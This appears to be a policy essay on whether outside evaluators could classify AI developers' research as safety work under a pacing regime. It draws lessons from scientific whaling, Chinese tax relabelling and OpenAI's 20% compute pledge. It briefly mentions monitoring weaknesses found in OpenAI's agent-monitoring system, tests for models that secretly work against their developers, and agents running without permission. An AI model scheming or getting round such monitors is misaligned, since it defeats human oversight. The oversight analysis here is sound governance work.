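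The remaining incentive is reputation. Amodei believes that responsible practices spread through a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false impression of what attracts staff. Recruits can also admire a waiting period that Anthropic has announced, but if they never see the company's decisions, they can't tell how strictly it applies the rule, so a developer gains little reputation by refusing a borderline project.

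Past reversals don't seem to have hurt Anthropic much. Its stock market debut in November, nine months after it dropped the pause commitment, raised $81 billion, the most of any company on record, according to WPXI. Investors may care about things other than safety promises. Customers and recruits may be less forgiving, but the company has had no trouble staying at the frontier.

Employees see the decisions, but telling the public that your employer has mislabelled a confidential project takes much more courage than signing the open letter of July 2026. More than 1,200 staff of frontier companies signed that letter, so many are clearly worried and willing to put their names to it, but OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, as Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes. An employee would also have to be sure that the project was mislabelled, and in unclear cases a colleague could honestly disagree.

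### Permits for scientific whaling

Whaling and tax law have longer records of what happens when the party that benefits from a research exemption helps apply it. The parallels to AI are analogies that the judges and economists who examined those records did not draw.

Under the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling of 1946, any member government may give its nationals a permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions it thinks fit. The scientific committee of the International Whaling Commission can criticise a permit but can't block it. A moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in 1986, and the next year Japan began a large research hunt in the Antarctic. The meat went on sale, which the convention allows. A second Antarctic programme, JARPA II, started in 2005 with annual targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks.

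Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010. On 31 March 2014 the judges ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the JARPA II permits were not for purposes of scientific research under the convention. They held that a government has discretion over whether to issue a permit and on what terms, but that whether the killing is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception".

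The court first asked whether Japan's whaling programme, JARPA II, involved scientific research at all, and then whether its design and implementation, including the use of lethal methods, were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. Under this standard, which the court called objective, it did not have to decide what Japanese officials really wanted. JARPA II passed the first step and failed the second. Japan had paid little attention to whether it could kill fewer whales or use other methods. Its catches fell far below the targets, to 103 minke whales in the 2012–13 season, yet it did not revise the programme and maintained that the research could still succeed. This suggested that the targets had been higher than the science required. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, based on data from nine animals.

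A reviewer could examine a claimed safety project in much the same way, by asking whether an older model would do, how the team worked out how much compute it needed, whether it used that much, what it has published, and when the project ends. Reviewers could answer these questions from records, without having to judge the team's motives. They would catch a capabilities project that used safety as a pretext, but not a well-designed project that served both safety and capabilities, because its design would be reasonable for the safety aim.

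The whaling case also shows how late such a review can come. By the time of the judgment, 27 years after the first Antarctic research hunt, Japan's two programmes had killed more than 10,000 minke whales. Outsiders can count whaling ships and carcasses, even far out at sea, but they have far less to observe when a developer runs a two-week project on its own chips.

Japan obeyed the ruling and killed no whales in the Antarctic the next season. In October 2015 it excluded disputes over living marine resources from the court's jurisdiction, and that winter it returned to the Antarctic under a new programme with an annual target of 333 minke whales. It left the convention in 2019, ended the Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The judges had corrected one classification, but Japan could still make the next one itself and could leave when the rules no longer suited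 it. Developers under a voluntary pacing regime could do the same.

### Relabelling for tax relief

Many governments tax companies less if they spend money on research and development, which gives companies a reason to label other spending as research. The economists Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Daniel Yi Xu measured this relabeling in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021). Under the scheme they studied, qualifying high-technology firms paid 15% tax on their profits instead of the usual 25%. From 2008, small firms had to spend at least 6% of their sales on research to qualify, medium-sized firms 4% and large firms 3%.

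A small change in the accounts could therefore save a firm a lot of tax. For example, a large firm with sales of 300 million yuan and profits of 30 million might spend 7.5 million, or 2.5% of sales, on research. If it reclassifies 1.5 million of office costs as research, it reaches 3% and saves 3 million yuan in tax each year, provided it meets the other conditions.

In tax records, the economists found unusually many firms just above each threshold and too few just below. This pattern alone doesn't show whether firms did more research to qualify or relabelled other expenses as research. But Chinese accounting rules count research spending as an administrative expense, and firms just above the thresholds reported suspiciously low administrative expenses of other kinds, which suggests relabelling. Using both patterns in a model of how firms choose between doing research and relabelling, they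 estimated that 24.2% of reported research spending was relabelled.

The figure could be higher or lower for AI developers. Chinese firms had to apply for certification and risked an audit, which limited how freely they could choose their labels, so a developer with no outside checks might relabel more. But a few large AI companies are under much closer public scrutiny than thousands of Chinese manufacturers, so they might relabel less.

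The economists' method may be more useful for AI than their estimate. They looked for the expense that shrank when reported research grew, which did not require inspecting any laboratories. If a developer's safety compute jumped in the first quarter under a new floor, and its compute for reinforcement learning fell by the same amount while the same teams ran the same kinds of jobs, an auditor would know where to start asking questions. Developers would have to start reporting their compute before the rule took effect to make this comparison possible. The comparison would be less useful for a short waiting period, which may end before there is enough data to show a pattern.

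The economists found that real research spending also rose under the Chinese scheme, and that even modest benefits to other firms would justify the cost. A pacing regime could also work despite some relabelling, particularly under a compute floor.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI in effect set itself a safety compute floor. It announced a new Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, and said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured so far to aligning superintelligent AI.

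OpenAI's pledge can be read in more than one way. It could mean setting aside a fifth of the chips the company had in 2023 for the whole four years. If OpenAI's total compute doubled every year, those chips would provide only 2.5% of it after three years. The pledge could also mean spreading a fifth of the 2023 compute over four years. That would be 5% of the 2023 amount each year, or about 0.6% of the total after three years of the same growth. Many people probably understood the pledge as a promise to spend 20% of all OpenAI's compute on alignment.

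Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Insiders spoke out only after ten months, and most did so anonymously. Vox revealed that OpenAI had made speaking out risky by requiring departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or face losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then withdrew this condition.

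When a group of US senators asked that summer whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, the company answered that it had always meant safety efforts across the whole company, rather than one team. This reading has some support, because OpenAI had said in the original announcement that many teams would contribute. But the announcement was about aligning superintelligence, and "safety efforts" could also include misuse filters and pre-release tests, which OpenAI needed for its products anyway. Under the broader reading, the company could meet its pledge without giving any extra chips to the researchers who had inspired it. It could do this by widening the category afterwards, without relabelling any project. The senators couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept its promise under either reading, because there was no agreed definition, there were no published accounts, and nobody outside the company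 was entitled to see the figures.

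## Whether third-party evaluators have the access and skill to classify research

Third-party evaluators test developers' models or examine their safety practices, and they are beginning to see the kind of internal records that the senators lacked. Six people from METR have been working inside Anthropic since at least October 2026, and four organisations have agreed to work inside OpenAI. No developer appears to have asked evaluators to decide what counts as safety research. Whether they could depends on how well their current skills apply to that task and on what developers let them see.

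### What evaluators do now

Most evaluators test models. METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026, according to its *Updates*, a dated list of its work. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and found several new ones. Apollo Research tests whether models secretly work against the people who train them, and Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs on its models.

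A research programme is harder to judge than a model. An evaluator can give a model the same task repeatedly and change one detail to see its effect, but nobody can rerun a year of research without one of its projects to see whether the next model would have been worse. Reviewers have to work out why a team did the work, and what else the developer could do with the results, largely from plans, budgets and messages that the developer's own staff wrote.

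Third-party evaluators have much of the technical skill needed to classify research. Someone who builds difficult tests for coding agents can follow a reinforcement learning run and can probably tell whether a study of cheating needs the newest model. Evaluators have had less reason to practise accounting for compute or tracing a method from one team's code into another's.

METR's reviews of developers' risk reports come closest to classifying research, because they judge a company's argument as well as its model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined whether Anthropic had shown that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of the report. METR did not think its methods at the time would work if a developer tried to game the review,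 which a classifying body has to expect.

METR (2026) has also disagreed with Anthropic, finding that the section on automated research in the company's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on unpublished evidence, some of which METR had seen through other work with the company.

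Like METR, a classifying body would often face cases in which the developer's claim might be true but its evidence is weak. METR could simply report that, but a classifying body would have to grant or refuse the exemption, so the rule must specify who bears the burden of proof.

### What classifying a project would take

The team in the earlier example wants to use a new model during a 90-day waiting period to find training data that teaches models to cheat.

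 A thorough review of their application would have eight steps:

1. The developer enters the project in a register, with its purpose, staff, compute budget and end date. The register has to cover all research, including work for which the developer wants no exemption. Otherwise reviewers can't see that the same people were collecting programming data for the next model a week earlier.
2. Reviewers compare the register with the compute accounts. If the registered projects add up to only 80% of the compute that went to research, they ask about the other 20%.
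3. They read the code and early results, to see whether the search picks out examples of cheating or simply examples that make models worse at programming.
4. They examine records of what the team asks the new model to do.
5. They interview team members in private, and ask why last year's model wouldn't be good enough.
6. They pick some computing jobs and sessions with the model at random and check that each belongs to the project on its label.
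7. They accept the project, refuse it or accept part of it, and give reasons that the team can appeal against.
8. Months later, they check where the results went. Cleaned training data is useful only if some later model trains on it, so the decision must state when that may happen.

The random checks don't need to be very large. Suppose 5% of the jobs labelled as part of a project belong to something else. A sample of 20 jobs has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. But reviewers also have to recognise a mislabelled job when they see one, and if they recognise only half, the chance of catching at least one with 60 checks falls to 78%. Sampling works well against careless labelling, but less well when a developer makes its mislabelled jobs look ordinary.

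### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may otherwise share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

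Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic normally withholds architecture details because it fears leaks, as evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when a question really calls for them. The six evaluators also work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work.

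METR may publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance. METR may then state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

Evaluators seem to have won some of this late in the negotiations. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One measure under discussion was to have a developer's employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

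Anthropic has also published a three-level scale of access for evaluators. Evaluators on the first level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was on this level in October, reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Evaluators on the second level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The third level adds access similar to an employee's, which only METR had in October.

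Another scale, common in writing about AI audits, sorts access by the kind of evidence auditors can examine. With black-box access, they can only send a model questions and read its answers. White-box access lets them examine the model's internal workings, and outside-the-box access covers its training code, data and related company documents. Classifying research depends mostly on outside-the-box access, because an evaluator with complete white-box access to a finished model would still know little about why a team ran an experiment.

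### OpenAI's terms for its four assessors

Under the programme OpenAI announced on 16 November, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire will each work on an agreed topic. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they can access, depending on the assessment: saved versions of models from different stages of training, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents, and the researchers responsible. METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish its findings.

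Apollo has disclosed the most about its terms. It will send six people for four months to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, thezvi) quotes the conditions for publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

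Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

OpenAI controls much of what Apollo sees. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that access covers only the agreed claims, particular models and set periods, and that OpenAI may withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI selects which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest candidates.

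Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and several researchers complained that these terms fell well short of it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators and deserves credit for admitting them voluntarily, but agrees that it has not kept Altman's promise. He is also somewhat disappointed in Anthropic. In his account of Amodei's November essay, Mowshowitz (thezvi) attributes the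 retreat at both companies partly to the desire, which even a well-meaning developer has, to protect intellectual property.

### How present access compares with what classification needs

The table compares the eight steps with the access the two companies have announced. For Anthropic, it includes the data METR received for a separate assessment of how fast the company's research is accelerating.

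| What reviewers need | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Register of all projects | None announced | None announced |
| Compute accounts | Figures for training compute, in the separate assessment | None announced |
| Code and results | Broad access to internal systems, usually without model architecture | Code, data and results relevant to each assessment |
| Records of model use | Spending on AI agents, in the separate assessment | Monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, for some assessors |
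| Private interviews | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Apollo may talk to approved employees |
| Random checks of jobs | None announced | None announced |
| Power to decide | None | None |
| Later check on results | None announced | None announced |

METR's six people could probably assemble a rough register from what Anthropic's staff tell them. Lack of access to the model's architecture would be a bigger problem, because without it a reviewer can't rule out that a supposed safety project made the model cheaper to train. Anthropic's exception might cover this, but then Anthropic would decide when its reviewer needs the evidence.

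At OpenAI, the missing messages matter more because a purpose test relies on what a team said about its project before anyone thought of applying for an exemption, and much of that will be in Slack. The list of approved employees could also keep evaluators from learning that a project has a second purpose, because the person most likely to mention it may not be on the list. OpenAI designed these terms for assessing particular claims about its models, and they may be quite adequate for that.

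The limits on publication would do less harm, because a classifying body can read a confidential plan, refuse the exemption and publish only the decision. Redactions mainly prevent outsiders from checking whether the body decided well.

### METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 is the closest thing to a trial of an evaluator inside a research programme. METR examined whether Anthropic was approaching a threshold the company had set for itself, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR's staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October, according to the summary reproduced in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

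According to Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms, internal surveys, records of which staff had contributed to progress, and about 15 interviews. The interviews had an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data altogether. Anthropic also gave METR a lot of help, including frequent meetings with the two employees METR considered best informed on the subject.

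METR's main published measurement combines many benchmark scores into one index and plots Anthropic's models on it by date, including three that the company had not released. From October 2025 the index rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. In interviews and surveys, Anthropic staff reported large gains from AI, and those who used the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR found such reports hard to interpret. Its overall estimate was that progress had doubled in speed, with a wide range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

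Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. She says the strongest objection to the benchmark analysis comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a single jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic had not redacted.

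That reply is hard for outsiders to check. METR submitted a report of roughly 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its general conclusions and describe how far they depended on the removed evidence. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal, and that much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster.

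METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had written that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private numbers, Rodriguez reports. Anthropic's statement was true, but a reader would probably not have guessed how close the company was to its threshold. An application for a safety exemption could mislead in the same way, even if every sentence in it were accurate. METR's result is good evidence that outsiders with internal data can notice this.

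METR's assessment is much weaker evidence that third-party evaluators could classify projects. METR measured the speed of the whole company and did not sort its research into safety and capabilities. The estimate is also too uncertain to show the effect of most single projects. If a supposed safety project made Anthropic's progress 2% faster, nobody could detect that in an estimate that ranges from 1.3 to 3.

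METR's understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, even with a cooperative company and weeks to spare. A reviewer who has to rule on the first set of documents might, without ever knowing it, give an answer that the third set would have reversed.

However, the records in METR's data that attribute progress to particular staff could be very useful for classification. If a company's own account of who made the next model more capable includes researchers on an exempt project, reviewers have a reason to look at that project again. A regulator that adjusts a safety compute floor in response to overall capabilities progress, as AI Futures Project suggests, would also need measurements much like the ones METR made. Evaluators seem better prepared to provide those measurements than to rule on hundreds of separate applications.

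### How errors accumulate

Nobody has measured how often evaluators would misclassify research, so the inputs to this calculation are only illustrative. Let *s* be the share of the compute submitted for exemption that is truly for safety research. Suppose reviewers wrongly accept 10% of the capabilities compute and wrongly refuse 10% of the safety compute. The capabilities share of the exempt compute is then

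(1 − *s*)(0.1) / [(1 − *s*)(0.1) + *s*(0.9)]

The top line is the capabilities compute that gets through, and the bottom line is everything that gets through.

| Safety share of submitted compute (*s*) | Safety compute accepted, per 100 units submitted | Capabilities compute accepted, per 100 units submitted | Capabilities share of exempt compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 72 | 2 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 54 | 4 | 7% |
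| 0.4 | 36 | 6 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 18 | 8 | 31% |

Reviewers whose error rates stay the same will exempt more capabilities research if a developer submits more of it. If reviewers accept 90% of safety research and wrongly exempt 10% of capabilities research, a developer that submits 60 units of safety work and 40 of capabilities work will have 54 units of safety work and 4 of capabilities work exempted. Capabilities research is then 7% of the exempted total. If the developer finds that refusals carry no penalty and submits another 200 units of capabilities work relabelled as safety research, the reviewers will exempt 24 units of capabilities research, and its share will rise to 31%. To bring that share back to 7%, they would have to cut their rate of false exemptions from 10% to about 1.7%.

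Requiring a second reviewer to accept each project could help. If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, the rate of false exemptions falls to 1%, and the capabilities share at *s* = 0.2 falls to about 5%. But the rate of false refusals rises from 10% to 19%. Independence is also an optimistic assumption, because a project that confuses one expert will often confuse another for the same reason.

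It may be more effective to discourage bad applications. A regulator could fine developers for misleading applications, or count refused compute against next year's allowance. It could also watch for a sudden fall in the acceptance rate, which would suggest that a developer has begun to relabel. With these error rates, reviewers accept 58% of the submitted compute when *s* is 0.6 and only 26% when it is 0.2.

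The calculation counts each unit of compute as either safety research or other research. Mixed projects may have no correct classification, in which case a reviewer's errors on them can't be counted. A regulator could still check how often reviewers agree by having several of them separately classify the same old projects before any of them decides a real case.

### Caseload, speed and staffing

The error rate won't stay at 10% if the reviewers run out of time. Suppose that the 100 units of compute in the first example represent 50 projects, and that each takes one reviewer three working days. Six reviewers would finish in 25 working days, or five weeks, which is more than half of a 60-day waiting period. After the developer adds its relabelled work, there are 150 projects and the review takes 15 weeks, which is longer than a 90-day wait. If the reviewers still have to finish in five weeks,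 they have one day for each project. If their rate of false exemptions doubles as a result, 47% of the exempt compute would be for capabilities research.

Three days per project is a guess, and it may be far too low for difficult cases. Apollo's six people have four months to assess four claims about OpenAI's models, or six person-months per claim. METR's assessment of acceleration took 11 weeks. Both tasks are deeper than most applications would require, but a large project that mixes safety and capabilities could easily take weeks to classify. At three days a project, six reviewers could handle 20 projects within Anthropic's own 14-day wait.

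Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that evaluators with this access get as many documents as an employee does, and may spend most of their time keeping up. In his experience, small security audit teams find real problems in the areas they reach but miss those elsewhere. However, he is talking about a full audit, and reviewers who only classify projects could ignore much of what an embedded evaluator has to read.

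Developers worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors, and one proposal in the October negotiations was to stop people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would also increase the number of evaluators needed. Six reviewers each at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would mean 30 people with rare skills, whom the same companies would like to hire. METR has recently raised commitments of about $71 million, but it already has plans for the money, including incident investigations and tests of monitoring systems.

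Separate teams may also reach different decisions on similar projects. If METR's team at Anthropic can't discuss a case even with METR colleagues, it won't know if reviewers elsewhere refused the same method a month ago. Short published rulings, with the technical details removed, would help keep the teams consistent. So would a shared panel for hard cases, though its members would know several developers' secrets and be an obvious target for thieves. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

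Reviewers could save time by accepting obvious safety work, such as protecting model weights, after a brief check, and by starting on the harder applications while the new model is still in training. If they concentrated on the projects that use the most compute, they could miss a small project that discovers a cheaper way to train models. AI systems could do some of the reading. The choice of rule would make a larger difference, because a compute floor lets reviewers work throughout the year. Six people working 220 days each could then spend more than eight person-days on each of the 150 projects, or examine a random sample in much greater depth.

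## Whether third-party evaluators would be independent enough

Even with enough time and the right records, reviewers could misclassify projects if they stood to gain from one answer. For this job, an evaluator is independent if no developer can reward it for accepting a project or punish it for refusing, and it has no strong reason of its own to prefer either answer. Infobae reports that Anthropic itself lists economic and operational independence among four conditions that evaluators of frontier models should meet. Evaluators may depend on developers for money, access, jobs and permission to publish. Their beliefs about AI can also bias them, even if they depend on nobody.

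### Money

METR, the only evaluator with Anthropic's highest level of access, takes no payment from AI companies. It relies on donations from foundations and individuals, plus a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses donations that employees of frontier companies make or direct. Its rule on employee donations used to be looser. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to them as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

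AI companies let METR use their models for free. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR has disclosed that this access, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. A law could make free access mandatory. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access for testing, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) notes.

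Apollo Research, one of the four assessors at OpenAI, thinks evaluators should charge for their work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks whoever commissions an evaluation to pay the market price. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, and it refuses separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not help evaluate it. These rules stop a company from paying for a particular verdict, but a company that dislikes Apollo's verdicts can still hire another evaluator next time.

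The consulting firm Accenture has a more obvious conflict. It is evaluating Anthropic's models and safety practices while another part of the firm promotes Anthropic's tools to corporate customers. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. Accenture's evaluators may well do honest work, but their colleagues could lose business if they refused to approve an Anthropic project.

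Evaluators funded by donations depend on donors instead. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, one philanthropic organisation, Coefficient Giving, dominates AI safety funding, and losing a few large grants can eliminate most of a group's income from one year to the next. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. METR names a more varied set of supporters, so losing one would probably hurt it less.

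### Access

Developers choose their evaluators, and CNA reports that experts consider this a threat to independence. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio, for example, agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days and got only four, although a standard adopted by several evaluators says that at least 20 are often necessary. An evaluator can protest, but the developer doesn't have to invite it back.

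An evaluator that has a dispute with a developer can't easily keep testing the developer's models without its cooperation. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes a review of seven developers, none of which fully protected independent researchers. The companies' terms of service allowed them to ban people who tested their models for safety flaws, or to threaten them with legal action. Even if outside testing were protected, it would be little use for classifying research.

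Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. Whichever account is right, such fear could make evaluators' interviews with employees less useful.

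### Careers and beliefs

Barnes founded METR in 2022 after three years at OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some staff of AI companies, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that such ties probably come with expertise, since people who know the technology will have crossed paths.

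Future jobs may bias reviewers more than past ones. Someone who hopes to work at Anthropic next year has a reason not to annoy the people who would hire them, and AI companies pay far more than a nonprofit can. A regulator could make reviewers wait a year or two before joining a company whose projects they had judged. But this would make reviewing less attractive, and METR already finds it hard to recruit enough people.

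Few people become evaluators unless they already worry about AI. METR's stated mission is based on the possibility of humanity losing control of AI systems, and Apollo wants to prevent the development of catastrophically dangerous ones. Such beliefs could make reviewers strict about anything that might speed up capabilities and generous towards alignment research. The strictness might offset the commercial pressure to be lenient. But where the law leaves doubtful cases open, reviewers will largely decide them according to their own fears, however the reviewers are funded.

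### Freedom to publish

Evaluators may hold back voluntarily even when a developer can't veto their findings. In early 2026 METR examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the need for good working relationships influenced the process and some of METR's judgments. Companies could leave the exercise at any point without the public learning of it. METR also contested few redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

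METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing all this. Still, the companies got these concessions without having to threaten anyone. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A classifying body can't avoid them, because if it refuses a project at OpenAI and accepts a similar one at Google, OpenAI will compare the two decisions.

### Judging one's own field

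Company money could bias any auditor. Evaluators who classify safety research would have a further conflict of interest, because many of them do safety research themselves. METR works on measuring agents, Apollo on scheming and Goodfire on interpretability, and a wide definition of safety research would favour all three fields.

Evaluators could gain directly from their own rulings. If developers could count compute donated to safety nonprofits towards a compute floor, as AI Futures Project suggests, METR could be ruling on its own supply of compute. It might also have to judge its collaborators' work. For instance, a developer might apply to exempt a monitoring project based on ideas from Redwood Research, METR's partner in testing OpenAI's monitoring. Donors have a stake too, since a foundation that has spent millions on interpretability would not want it classified as capabilities research.

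The strength of this conflict depends on the pacing rule. Under a compute floor, accepting a capabilities project takes compute away from real safety research, so safety researchers have good reason to keep the definition narrow, except perhaps for their own speciality. Under a waiting period, there is no fixed quantity to share out, so reviewers lose nothing by being generous, and their colleagues at the labs get to use the best model earlier.

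Evaluators' involvement in safety research arguably makes them competent to judge it. Someone who has trained probes will see sooner than a lawyer that a probe meant to detect lies could also be used to train a better model. Scientists routinely review papers in their own fields for the same reason. This is a good argument for letting safety researchers apply the definition of safety research, but a weaker one for letting them write it. A reviewer can judge whether a project fits a published definition of interpretability without also deciding whether interpretability should be exempt. Evaluators that rule on a compute floor should also be ineligible for donated compute.

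### From adviser to gatekeeper

NPR reports one estimate that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, and METR is unusually prominent among them. Besides working inside Anthropic and carrying out two assessments at OpenAI, it advises the European AI Office and is a partner of the UK's AI Security Institute, which helps to fund it. ChinaTalk refers to "METR's monopoly on trust". If METR misunderstood some kind of research, it could make the same mistake at every developer, and the governments best placed to notice might be relying on its advice. Its position gives it some protection, because Anthropic would find it embarrassing to dismiss METR and hard to find an equally trusted replacement. A regulator that lost confidence in METR would also struggle to replace it.

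At present, a critical report causes a developer some embarrassment. A refused exemption could shorten its lead over competitors by weeks, so companies would try much harder to change the decision. They could complain to the regulator, offer reviewers jobs, look for errors in earlier rulings, or sue. METR's recent funding commitments of about $71 million are less than a thousandth of what Anthropic raised in its stock market debut, and a lawsuit could be ruinous even if METR won.

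People harmed by an exempted experiment could also sue the reviewers, for instance if it escaped and damaged their systems. But a developer whose request is refused knows at once and has lawyers ready, whereas the victims of an accident may never learn that anyone granted an exemption. Fear of being sued would therefore tend to make reviewers lenient. A law could protect reviewers from liability for decisions made in good faith but not for gross negligence. Alternatively, evaluators could recommend a decision and a public agency could make it, so that the developer would mainly have to sue the agency.

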